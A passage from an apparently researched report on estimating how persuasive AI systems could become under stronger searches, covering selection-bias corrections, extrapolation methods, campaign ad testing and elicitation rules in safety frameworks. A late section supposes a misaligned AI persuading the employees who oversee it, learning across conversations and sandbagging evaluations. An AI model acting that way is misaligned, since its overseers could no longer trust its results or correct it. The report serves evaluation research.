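So far, the evaluator has tested a fixed list of prompts once. Many searches instead run in rounds, dropping weak prompts and giving more participants to the strong ones. Suppose 16 equally persuasive prompts each get 50 people, the top four get another 50 each, and the evaluator combines both rounds. After the first round, the four finalists' scores are on average 3.4 points too high, and half of that error remains in their combined scores. The final winner's score is on average more than 3 points too high, but applying the overstatement formula to only the four finalists would give about 2.1 points.

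A bandit algorithm continuously shifts participants toward whichever condition is ahead. *Asymptotic Representations for Sequential Decisions, Adaptive Experiments, and Batched Bandits* (2023) explains that when conditions are equally effective, the share of participants each receives remains random even in a large experiment. The usual test statistics then don't follow a bell curve, so ordinary intervals and significance tests are invalid.

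Correction is harder when people or programs write new prompts after reading the results. Conditional inference requires knowing which scores would have led to the same winner, and nobody can know that if different scores in the first round would have led to different prompts in the second. A bootstrap that reruns only the final choice doesn't correct for luck in earlier rounds. Shrinkage is less vulnerable in principle, because a Bayesian calculation that includes all the data gives the same answer however the evaluator assigned participants to prompts. But it still needs a correct prior, and one bell curve is unlikely to describe both the original prompts and rewrites of the winners.

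Chen and Andrews (2023), in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, show that when an experiment is run in batches and nothing restricts how earlier results shaped it, the best method is to use only the last batch. If the evaluator fixed the winner before that batch, it is in effect a held-out sample. The evaluator can use more of the data if they followed a rule that linear inequalities can describe, such as keeping the four highest scores, but not if they read the transcripts and improved the best prompt.

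SIREN, a procedure that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose for AI benchmarks, accepts any kind of search but requires data that the search didn't use. An evaluator who set participants aside can therefore use it without recruiting more. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator ends the search and freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. The evaluator splits the unused data at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
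3. A formula called softmax turns each candidate's result on the scoring half into a weight, so that better candidates get more weight but none gets all of it.
4. The evaluator applies these weights to the candidates' results on the held-out half.
5. The evaluator repeats the split, ten times in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and averages the results.
6. A bootstrap calculates the interval, taking account of each task's effect on the weights as well as on the held-out results.

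The mathematical guarantee requires a fixed shortlist, independent tasks, a large enough pool of data and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Picking the top candidate in each split violates the last condition, because a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner. In simulations with near-ties, intervals based on such picks had coverage as low as 89.8%, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for softmax.

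The smooth weights also mean that SIREN estimates the average effect of choosing among the candidates at random, with better ones favoured, rather than the effect of the best candidate. Suppose a shortlist has four prompts with true effects of 10, 9, 9 and 8 points. With the default setting and scores entered in points, SIREN estimates a value of about 9.5. If the evaluator divides the same scores by 100, as Zhang and colleagues do by scoring accuracy from 0 to 1, the weights become almost equal and the target falls to 9.0 points, the plain average. SIREN's default is therefore a poor choice for estimating a ceiling. A setting that puts more weight on the top candidate comes closer, but the interval becomes less reliable when candidates are nearly tied.

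This difference in targets also complicates SIREN's test results. Zhang and colleagues used two search programs to tune instructions for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The reference value was the value of SIREN's own weighted rule. With random search on mathematics, the top score was 3.1 percentage points above this reference on average, while SIREN's estimate was almost exactly equal to it. The 3.1 points therefore include both luck and the best candidate's real advantage over a weighted average.

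### Which correction to use

Berman and colleagues argue that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the effect of the selected option, the effect of the best option, or the loss from choosing the wrong one. For a persuasion test, it also depends on how the evaluator ran the search and how close the leading conditions are.

| Design of the test | Suitable method | What it estimates | When it fails |
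|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar conditions on a fixed list | Shrinkage | True effect of the selected condition | One condition stands apart, or weak ones inflate the spread |
| Fixed list, and the evaluator needs an upper limit | Largest upper limit, ordinary or simultaneous | Upper limit for the best tested condition | Somebody finds a stronger condition outside the list |
| Fixed list with a clear winner | Conditional inference | True effect of that particular winner | The runner-up is close |
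| Fixed list with close leaders | Hybrid inference | True effect of the selected condition, with coverage on average over possible winners | The reader needs a guarantee for one particular winner |
| Fixed list, with individual results available | m-out-of-N bootstrap | Average true effect of whichever condition wins | Groups are small, or the winner is far ahead |
| Several rounds under a fixed rule for dropping conditions | Conditional inference that includes the rule | True effect of the final winner | Somebody departed from the rule |
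| Free search, with unused data and a frozen shortlist | SIREN | Value of a weighted choice from the shortlist | The reader needs the effect of the single best condition |
| Free search, with no unused data | None of these; test the winner on new people | True effect of the selected condition | The evaluator changes the winner after seeing the new result |

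## What a larger search would find

A held-out sample or a statistical correction can accurately estimate the selected condition's true effect. A persuader could still do better with a condition that the evaluator tested but did not select, or with one that nobody tried. In the invented test of 16 prompts, the selected prompt has an average true effect of 10.6 points, while the best of the 16 averages 11.6. If the evaluator had drawn 100 prompts from the same distribution, the best would average 12.8.

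Even the 11.6 is hard to estimate from data. Van Hasselt shows that in most cases of interest, there is no unbiased estimator of the highest true mean among several options. An evaluator can set an upper limit for the tested conditions, as described earlier, but that limit doesn't cover the other 84 prompts. Estimating what they would add requires evidence of how results improve as the search grows.

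### Plotting the best result against the budget

Machine learning researchers have a similar problem with hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training a model. A team that tries more settings will usually report a better result. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed reporting the expected best result for every budget up to the one used. In one example, they classified the sentiment of sentences with a simple statistical model (logistic regression) and a neural network, trying 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network did with larger budgets. Comparing only the best of 50 results would have hidden logistic regression's advantage at small budgets.

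The curve needs no new trials. A researcher with B scores considers every way of drawing n of them, notes the highest score in each draw and averages these. Suppose four prompts scored 6, 8, 9 and 13 points. For a budget of two prompts, the estimator that Dodge and colleagues used averages over all 16 ordered pairs, including pairs that contain the same prompt twice, and gives 10.4. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimator is too low on average. A real search wouldn't spend its second trial on the same prompt, so they averaged over the six pairs of different prompts, which gives 10.8. With the scores ordered from v₁ (lowest) to v_B (highest), their formula is

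expected best of n = Σ_j [C(j−1, n−1) / C(B, n)] × v_j

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction in brackets is the share of all sets of n in which v_j is the highest score.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, confirmed the bias but still recommended their original estimator. The unbiased one varied more from sample to sample, and with 15 to 30 trials it more often ranked the worse of two models higher.

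Having so few trials is a bigger problem than the choice of estimator. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) drew two samples of 25 trials from the same data and got opposite answers about whether one model ever beat another. They developed confidence bands for the whole curve, but the upper band for the expected best result is infinite unless the score has a known maximum. Persuasive effects have a known maximum. If the control group ends at 50 on a 0–100 scale, no effect can exceed 50 points. But with only 16 conditions, the upper band for the best of 16 would be close to 50, which is almost uninformative. Lourie and colleagues prefer a curve of the median best result, which doesn't need a known maximum.

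These curves have to flatten towards the right because no draw from the B scores can exceed the highest of them, so the flattening isn't a sign that the search was nearly exhausted. Dodge and colleagues made no claim about budgets larger than the one they had used.

They also assumed that each trial was an independent random draw. Persuasion researchers write their prompts deliberately and probably start with their best ideas, so the next 16 prompts may be worse than the first 16 unless the researchers have learned something from the results.

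### Keeping noise out of the curve

The highest measured score rises as a search grows, even when the added prompts are no better. If every prompt has a true effect of 9 points and the evaluator tests each on 100 people, the top score averages 11.1 points with 4 prompts, 12.5 with 16 and 14.0 with 100. The estimator from Tang and colleagues doesn't solve this, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the highest measured score, not of the true effect of the prompt that got it.

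A larger search can even make the result worse. Hu and Tang show that if all the rewrites in a loop like theirs are slightly and equally harmful, testing more of them per round makes real performance decline faster, although every adopted rewrite shows a measured gain. This happens even when each round uses fresh questions.

An evaluator who has held-out scores for all the prompts can plot the winning prompt's expected held-out score against the size of the search. The evaluator keeps the weights in the formula above, because the search scores still determine which prompt would win each draw, and replaces each v_j with the same prompt's held-out score. For example, prompts that scored 6, 8, 9 and 13 in the search might score 8, 9, 9 and 10 on new people.

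| Prompts in the search | Expected highest search score | Expected held-out score of the chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 10.0 |

The last column gives an unbiased estimate of how persuasive the chosen prompt would be after a search of each size. This estimate is noisier than one from a held-out test of the chosen prompt alone.

A budget can also pay for more people per prompt. For normally distributed effects, the earlier formulas give the expected result of any combination:

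expected true effect of the selected prompt = average + κ_K × s²/√(s² + e²)

The next table applies this to the invented example. Each row shows a division of participants that comes close to the best possible result for that budget.

| Participants, excluding controls | Prompts | People per prompt | Average top score | Average true effect of the selected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 50 | 13.6 | 10.0 |
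| 1,600 | 16 | 100 | 13.4 | 10.6 |
| 6,400 | 32 | 200 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
| 25,600 | 64 | 400 | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| 102,400 | 128 | 800 | 13.3 | 12.5 |

Each fourfold increase in participants adds 0.6 or 0.7 points to the true effect. The top score hardly changes, because larger groups reduce the inflation from luck by about as much as the wider search improves the best prompt. Judging by the top scores alone, 100,000 extra participants would seem to have achieved nothing.

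### Methods outside the distribution

The increase from 11.6 to 12.8 assumes that the other 84 prompts resemble the first 16. On the same assumption, the best of 1,000 prompts would average 13.9 points and the best of 10,000 would average 14.8, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts would add only about one point.

The calculation doesn't cover new kinds of method, because they fall outside this distribution. In the invented example, a newer model might add 3.5 points to every prompt, as much as the gap between the two GPT-4o releases. The best of 16 prompts would then average 15.1 points, more than the best of 10,000 on the older model. An evaluator can extrapolate to more prompts, but needs separate evidence about further training, re-ranking or anything else the search left out.

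### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used to estimate how often events larger than any in the data, such as a once-in-a-century flood, will occur. For most distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns: they approach a fixed limit, become rapidly rarer without a limit, or have a heavy tail, in which values far above the rest keep turning up. A researcher fits one of these patterns to the highest observations and uses it to predict the highest value in a larger sample.

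The prediction's accuracy depends on the fitted tail, and a small search reveals very little about the tail. The table shows three invented distributions of true effects, each with an average of 9 points and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Distribution of true effects | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 6.4 to 11.6 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Bell curve | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
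| Exponential, starting at 7.5 | 12.6 | 15.3 | 18.7 |

With 16 prompts, the expected best effects differ by at most 1.3 points, less than the standard error of 2 points for a single prompt tested on 100 people. With 1,000 prompts, they differ by 7 points. Identifying which of the three patterns applies wouldn't be enough to predict what a larger search would find, because the bell curve and the exponential distribution belong to the same pattern.

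A few dozen conditions are rarely enough to choose between such curves. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that estimators from extreme value theory use only the observations relevant to the tail, which are far fewer than the full sample. The top tenth of 64 combinations of model, training and prompt is six. The scores also contain sampling error, and extrapolating from them counts that error as real variation. In the 16-prompt example, a bell curve fitted to the measured scores would predict a best score of 17.1 points among 1,000 prompts, while the best true effect would average 13.9.

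Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, avoid this last error by modelling the noise separately. They assume that near the best hyperparameters, the true score falls away smoothly, like the ground around the top of a rounded hill. The chance that a random choice of hyperparameters scores within a given distance of the best possible score is then proportional to that distance raised to the power γ/2, where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving the remaining gap takes about twice as many trials if γ is 2, and eight times as many if γ is 6. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models in each of three settings and found that this form fitted the scores closely. When they used it to extrapolate from samples of 48 trials, the confidence bands were much narrower than those of their earlier method, but the point estimates were mostly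 a smoothed version of the older curve.

Persuasion prompts don't fit this model well. A learning rate or the number of facts a prompt asks for can change in tiny steps, but storytelling can't be changed gradually into moral reframing. The range of settings must also include the best one, and an evaluator of a persuasion ceiling doesn't know whether it does.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also used extreme value theory to predict from a small test whether any of a much larger number of queries would make a language model misbehave. For each test query, they estimated the probability of an unwanted response and converted it to a score. They fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity, then extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

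One method uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. In tests involving requests for dangerous information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The estimate of 12.8 points for 100 prompts came from the same kind of calculation as the simpler method, so it could also be too low if the real distribution has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related forecast of the probability that the worst of n unseen queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. If each query has a probability p of staying below that level, the forecast is 1 − pⁿ.

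These forecasts used far better data than a persuasion evaluator could expect to have. Jones and colleagues could calculate many of their probabilities directly from the model, whereas testing 1,000 persuasion conditions on 100 people each would take 100,000 participants. They also assumed that the new queries came from the same distribution as the test queries, which excludes an adversary who learns from failed attempts. They warn that relying on ten scores makes a forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. Accuracy within a factor of ten is useful for a probability that might be one in a thousand or one in a billion, but for a persuasive effect of 12 points it would mean anything from 1.2 to 120.

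### The persuader's own winner's curse

A persuader who searches for the best prompt has the same problem as the evaluator. Luck can raise a prompt's score in the persuader's tests, but it won't make the prompt more persuasive to other people. A campaign that ran the 16-prompt test with 1,600 participants might believe it had found a prompt worth 13.4 points, but on average it would get 10.6.

The campaign's gain therefore depends on both how many prompts it has and how accurately it can test them. If it had no test or other way to tell the prompts apart, it would gain 9 points on average, whether it had 16 prompts or 1,000. With perfect measurement, it would gain 11.6 points from 16 prompts and 13.9 from 1,000.

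The effect an evaluator should estimate therefore depends on how many people the actor can test prompts on. The best true effect among 100 prompts, 12.8 points, is an upper limit for an actor who has those prompts and can measure each one perfectly. An actor who can test each prompt on only 100 people gets 11.3 points. The last column of the budget table shows what actors with different numbers of test participants could expect, but the evaluator still has to decide which number is realistic for a given actor.

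Some persuaders can measure results without running surveys. A fraudster sees who pays and can compare scripts over thousands of conversations. A political campaign can't see how individuals vote, so it has to rely on a substitute such as survey answers, and the message that does best in a survey may not win the most votes.

### What political campaigns gain from testing

Political campaigns have been running this kind of search for years. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns ran through Swayable, an ad-testing company. The campaigns tested 617 video ads with about 500,000 respondents. Participants watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The archive includes every eligible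 experiment, so campaigns couldn't leave out ads that didn't work.

The researchers subtracted sampling error to estimate how much the ads' true effects varied. The table gives effects on intended vote in points on a 0–100 scale. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the 2018 standard deviation in the article's text from 1.5 to 1.4.

| Elections | People per ad | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
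|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On average, the standard deviation was about half the mean effect, so an ad 50% more persuasive than average was not unusual, but finding one was harder. If individual answers varied by 20 points, as in the invented example, about 70% of a winning ad's measured lead would have been real in 2018, but only about a sixth in the 2020 races. Answers about voting probably vary more, which would make the real share even smaller.

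Testing can still pay off. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that paid $15,000 to make each ad and $2.50 for each survey respondent. Without testing, advertising won one vote per $200. With testing, the campaign ran the ad with the highest measured effect, but the simulation counted that ad's true effect, so the results already account for the winner's curse in the campaign's choice of ad. The best strategy was to spend about 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing when ads' effects varied as much as in the archive, and not to test when they hardly varied.

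A campaign with $1 million gained 1,581 votes from testing on top of the 5,000 it would have won anyway, an increase of 32%. A campaign with $5 million, which could afford to test more ads on more people, gained 15,197 on top of 25,000, an increase of 61%. Because testing also left the larger campaign less money for airtime, its chosen ad must have been about 80% more persuasive than average.

These votes are simulated, and the simulation assumes that the average effect of ads and the differences between ads shrink by the same proportion outside a survey. The researchers know of no test of this assumption. They estimate that survey effects are about 100 times as large as effects on actual votes. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, although the company agreed in advance that the other four could publish whatever they found.

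The percentage gains would be smaller for the invented AI prompts, because the standard deviation of their effects is only a sixth of the average. Choosing among 16 of them with 1,600 participants yields a prompt 18% more persuasive than average, but that gain of 1.6 points is larger than the average effect of a 2020 ad.

The archive also suggests that general rules can't always replace testing. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts predicted an ad's effect. Hardly any did so consistently, and features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. Rankings of individual ads seem to last longer. When the researchers reanalysed earlier studies that had retested policy ads after six months, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. A campaign could therefore reuse a winning ad for some months, but it would probably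 have to search again at the next election.

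## Whether the search matched a determined actor or a misaligned system

The campaigns in the Swayable archive knew their own budgets, but an evaluator of an AI system has to estimate what someone else could achieve, often using resources the evaluator lacks.

### Matching the search to an actor

An evaluator can check for under-elicitation, meaning a search too weak to reveal what the model can do, in six steps:

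1. Name the actor, the people it wants to persuade, what it wants them to think or do, and the date.
2. List the actor's resources: access to the model (a chat window, a programming interface or the parameters themselves), training data, compute, expertise, live feedback on what works, time, and contact with its targets.
3. Mark whether the evaluation used each resource fully, partly or not at all.
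4. For each gap, find the closest experiment and estimate how many points the missing resource would add, with a range. Where no experiment comes close, write "unknown" instead of zero.
5. List separately the test conditions that made participants easier or harder to persuade than the actor's real targets.
6. Combine the estimates, allowing for overlap between them.

The goal in step 1 matters because a good method for one goal may be a poor one for another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared effects on opinions with effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the two were uncorrelated. In a second study, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for changing behaviour. An evaluator who used the facts-and-evidence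 prompt to estimate the most a petition organiser could achieve would be using the wrong method, however carefully they measured its effect.

### The *Levers* experiments and a well-funded campaign

Suppose the actor is a political campaign in autumn 2026 trying to change British voters' opinions on an issue. It can use the latest closed models, train large open ones, hire machine-learning engineers and run 100,000 test conversations over six months. Hackenburg and colleagues finished collecting their data in May 2025 and estimated an effect of 15.9 points with every method at its best. The campaign would have no great advantage over them in expertise or test participants, since they trained a 405-billion-parameter model and had 76,977 participants. It could still add several things. The last column of the table gives rough estimates, which the following paragraphs derive from the published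 results.

| Resource | What the study used | What the campaign could add | Possible gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 19, the newest from early 2025 | Models released since then | 0 to 3.5 |
| Prompts | 8 | 100 or more | About 1 |
| Choice among replies | Candidates from one prompt at a time | Candidates from several prompts | 0 to 1.7 |
| Personal data | Starting opinion, stated reasons and nine other details | Voter files and message histories | 0 to 1 |
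| Willingness to lie | One model with instructions to fabricate | The same with newer models | About 0 |
| Training and feedback | Imitation, on open models only | Reinforcement learning from people's reactions | Unknown |
| Contact with targets | 2 to 10 turns in one sitting | Repeated contact over weeks | Unknown |

The 3.5-point gain for newer models is the gap between two GPT-4o releases that came out about seven months apart. Another jump of that size is possible, but the evidence so far doesn't show one. In their later study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with the facts-and-evidence prompt and measured an average effect of about 13 points. The March 2025 GPT-4o had probably reached about the same level with that prompt. This comparison may miss an advance by the best models, because the newer average also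 includes older models such as ChatGPT-4o and the two studies used different issues and control groups.

Paying for a larger model may not help much. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points across all models (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among models that the developers had trained with their own methods, the gain was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85).

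The estimate for prompts assumes that their true effects have a standard deviation of about 1 point, as they seemed to in *Levers*. The best of 100 similar prompts would then be about 1.1 points better than the best of eight. The campaign would get the full gain only if it could identify the best prompt.

Re-ranking added 1.7 points less for closed models than for open ones, perhaps because the closed models' candidate replies were too similar. Generating candidates from several prompts would make them more varied and might close that gap.

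The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put the participant's starting opinion and reasons in the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details, and gave the details to the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any study. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a much larger figure from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. The odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher for GPT-4 with personal information than for humans without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information.

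Dishonesty alone seems to add little to persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt, a difference that chance could explain. But this was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

Training the closed models by imitation might not have added much, since it hardly helped the open ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries replies and learns from how well they work, is a more serious gap.

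The largest known gains in the table add up to about 7 points, which would raise the estimate from 15.9 to 23. That is probably too high for a single conversation, because some of the gains overlap. For example, a reward model that chooses among replies from many prompts already gets part of the benefit of a better prompt. But the total leaves out both unknowns, and the 15.9 estimate could easily be off by 2 points. The experiments therefore support a range of roughly 16 to 23 points for the campaign's best single conversation, without reinforcement learning and under survey conditions.

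### Conditions that made people easier to persuade

The survey conditions probably make the estimate too high for ordinary life. Participants had signed up for a paid study and set aside time for it. They could collect their fee after two turns, but most stayed much longer, which suggests they found the conversation interesting. A voter who gets an unexpected message on a phone may not answer. In the survey, no opposing campaign replied to the AI's arguments, and participants gave their opinions again right after the conversation.

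These conditions affect how many people a campaign could reach and how long the effect would last, so they don't compensate for a weak search. If one in 20 voters contacted completes a conversation, and the AI moves those voters by 15.9 points, the average effect on everyone contacted is 0.8 points. A stronger search could raise the 15.9 points, but it wouldn't increase the share of voters who complete a conversation. In the study of expert persuaders, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. If the campaign's effect faded as much, it would be about 0.1 points by then.

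Some test conditions may have made the AI less persuasive than it would be in real use. It talked with strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues point to evidence that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. An influence operation could build an online friendship before raising politics. Concealing that the persuader is an AI may matter less, since labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to reduce their effect.

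### Stronger training and longer contact

Recent work offers some evidence on the two unknowns in the table. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes PROBE-RPO, a way of training models to persuade over several turns. It probes the listener's belief during the conversation and rewards the model for each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning might reward only the listener's final opinion, which doesn't show which reply helped. PROBE-RPO clearly outperformed both untrained models with persuasive prompts and models that learned only from the final outcome. The trained model also developed a habit of finding out what stood in the way of agreement and then addressing it.

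All the listeners in this work were language models. The method succeeded with simulated listeners it hadn't trained on, which makes it less likely that it exploited the quirks of one model. But language models may share quirks that people don't have. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find better strategies when feedback is easy to get, but weak evidence about how many points it would add with people.

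Real people can also provide feedback during a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) introduces a platform that asks participants for their beliefs before the conversation, at each turn, and afterward. Its human data come from 255 four-turn conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade people in the US. That is very little for training a model, since the reward model in *Levers* was trained on 56,283 conversations. A campaign with 100,000 test conversations could collect enough data, although repeated questions might make people more guarded or more attentive.

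Researchers have also started to study longer contact. In *Talk2AI* (2026), each participant discussed one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) with the same AI model in four weekly sessions. The dataset has more than 30,000 turns and lets researchers follow opinions from session to session, but its models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer among the strongest.

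*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a larger experiment that assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal advice over three weeks, each with at least seven turns. The AI wasn't arguing for anything, but the effect in the title, on how people felt about talking to other people, suggests that repeated conversations can change attitudes even when nobody is trying to change them.

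Neither project measures what a campaign would gain by returning to the same voter with the same goal. Each new conversation might renew an effect that had faded, or people might tire of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Their donation experiment gives some reason to doubt that effects last, because 4.5 months after a single conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

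### What official frameworks require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) comes closest to requiring a comparison with a particular actor. The Code is voluntary, and according to the Commission, independent experts prepared it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models, requires them to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario. The methods it mentions include prompts, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task) and extra computation while the model answers.

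The developer chooses the actor when it writes the risk scenario. A developer that considered only amateurs would only have to match a weak opponent, although it would still have to use state-of-the-art methods. The Code clearly covers persuasion, since it lists harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks and describes the possible targets as large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". That description fits both a national campaign and a system that tries to influence the officials who oversee it.

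The Code also requires developers to give their evaluation teams enough staff, compute and time, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. That would be short for a serious search with human participants. The *Levers* experiments took more than five months and the study of expert persuaders took seven.

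OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It defines risk tiers for weapons and cyber attacks partly by who would benefit, such as novices, experts or small organisations, but it has no such tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may address it better than evaluation before release. Monitoring can catch influence operations that use OpenAI's services, but it doesn't measure how persuasive a model could become. Without such a measurement, OpenAI has no result to treat as a lower bound for persuasion.

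In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the decision and quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection was about safety testing in general, but it matters for persuasion because post-training produced some of the largest differences in persuasiveness in *Levers*.

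Google DeepMind has done more to test for manipulation. According to King, the company has added an exploratory capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, possibly causing severe harm. In the announcement, King doesn't specify who might misuse the model or what resources they would have. The company's nine studies used one model with two prompts, which would be a limited search if the actor were a government. DeepMind plans to examine audio, video, images and agentic abilities, which let a model pursue a goal over many steps.

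The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with the Code's elicitation rule and provides some evidence of Anthropic's practice. It credits Anthropic with adapting the amount of computation in tests of cyber abilities and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Careful elicitation in those areas doesn't show how hard the company has searched for persuasive ability.

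Guidance from evaluators is more general. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that tests of dangerous capabilities must reach the upper limit of what a model can do, using methods that range from careful prompts to external tools. A safety framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, draws on the Code and requires state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating models. An evaluator of persuasion who adopts both standards still has to decide whether to match the search of a determined actor or that of a misaligned system.

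### A misaligned system as the persuader

The actor could also be the AI system itself. A misaligned system inside a company might try to persuade a handful of employees to approve a decision or overlook a problem. Its advantages would differ from a campaign's. The employees might work with it every day and would read its messages as part of their job. But they might also know that it could be misaligned and check its claims. An average effect on thousands of strangers in a survey is a poor guide to how well the system would persuade these employees.

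A capable system wouldn't have to rely on prompts written by people. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, tested whether strong models can build scaffolds that make weaker models perform better. The tasks were text questions about what characters in a story or a household believe, want or intend. Each builder, such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, worked as follows:

1. It read the instructions, an example of how to call the weaker model, and 195 questions with their answers.
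2. It wrote a scaffold, which could contain prompts, checks, worked examples or ordinary computer code.
3. It ran the weaker model with this scaffold on the 195 questions and looked at the errors.
4. It revised the scaffold and repeated the test until it was satisfied.
5. A human evaluator ran the final scaffold on 3,900 test questions without further help from the builder.

The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 49% to 91%, and every builder set-up improved on the original. Luck explains very little of this gain. The 91% is the best of many runs, but with 3,900 questions its standard error is only about half a point. The test set may also have included the 195 practice questions, since it is the same size as the four full benchmarks combined. Even if the scaffold answered all of those correctly, they would raise its score by only about half a point.

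The method would be harder to use for persuasion. Much of the improvement came from moving reasoning into fixed code and enforcing the correct answer format. On one benchmark, the best scaffolds turned the questions into rules that a program could follow. The builders also got exact feedback from their 195 questions, but political arguments have no answer key, and an average over 195 conversations has a standard error of about 1.4 points if opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points. A system that revised its method after such a test would often be responding to noise. It could practise on simulated people, as PROBE-RPO did, but would then inherit the simulation's errors.

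A widely used chatbot could collect much better data. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. An average over a million conversations would have a standard error of only 0.02 points, small enough to detect almost any useful difference between methods. To learn from these conversations, the system would need some sign of whether it had persuaded each person, and a way to carry what it learned into later conversations, such as shared memory or influence over its own training. A developer can restrict both and can look for coordinated behaviour in the records. If a system deliberately underperformed in an evaluation, the measured effect would understate its ability by an unknown amount. The Code tells developers to minimise this risk.

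The existing persuasion experiments don't measure these abilities. In both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, people designed the prompts and the training, and no model carried lessons from one live conversation to the next by itself. The participants weren't responsible for supervising the model and had little to lose by changing their minds. Qian and colleagues tested scaffold building, but not on persuasion. PROBE-RPO covers persuasion, but with simulated listeners and a goal the researchers set. An evaluator who follows the six steps for a misaligned system would therefore have to write "unknown" beside most of its special advantages.

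### Whether human limits restrain every actor

A sceptic can argue that these unknowns matter less than they seem to, because every persuader faces the same human psychology. Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and others that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. On this view, people judge a message by what they already believe and how much they trust its source. Better methods would then bring diminishing gains, and a determined actor would be only slightly ahead of a competent evaluator.

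Attention is a second limit. Long conversations full of information change opinions most, but few people may want them outside a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues add that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each of them. Getting twice as many people to read a message may therefore be easier than making it twice as persuasive. Platforms can also restrict access with identity checks.

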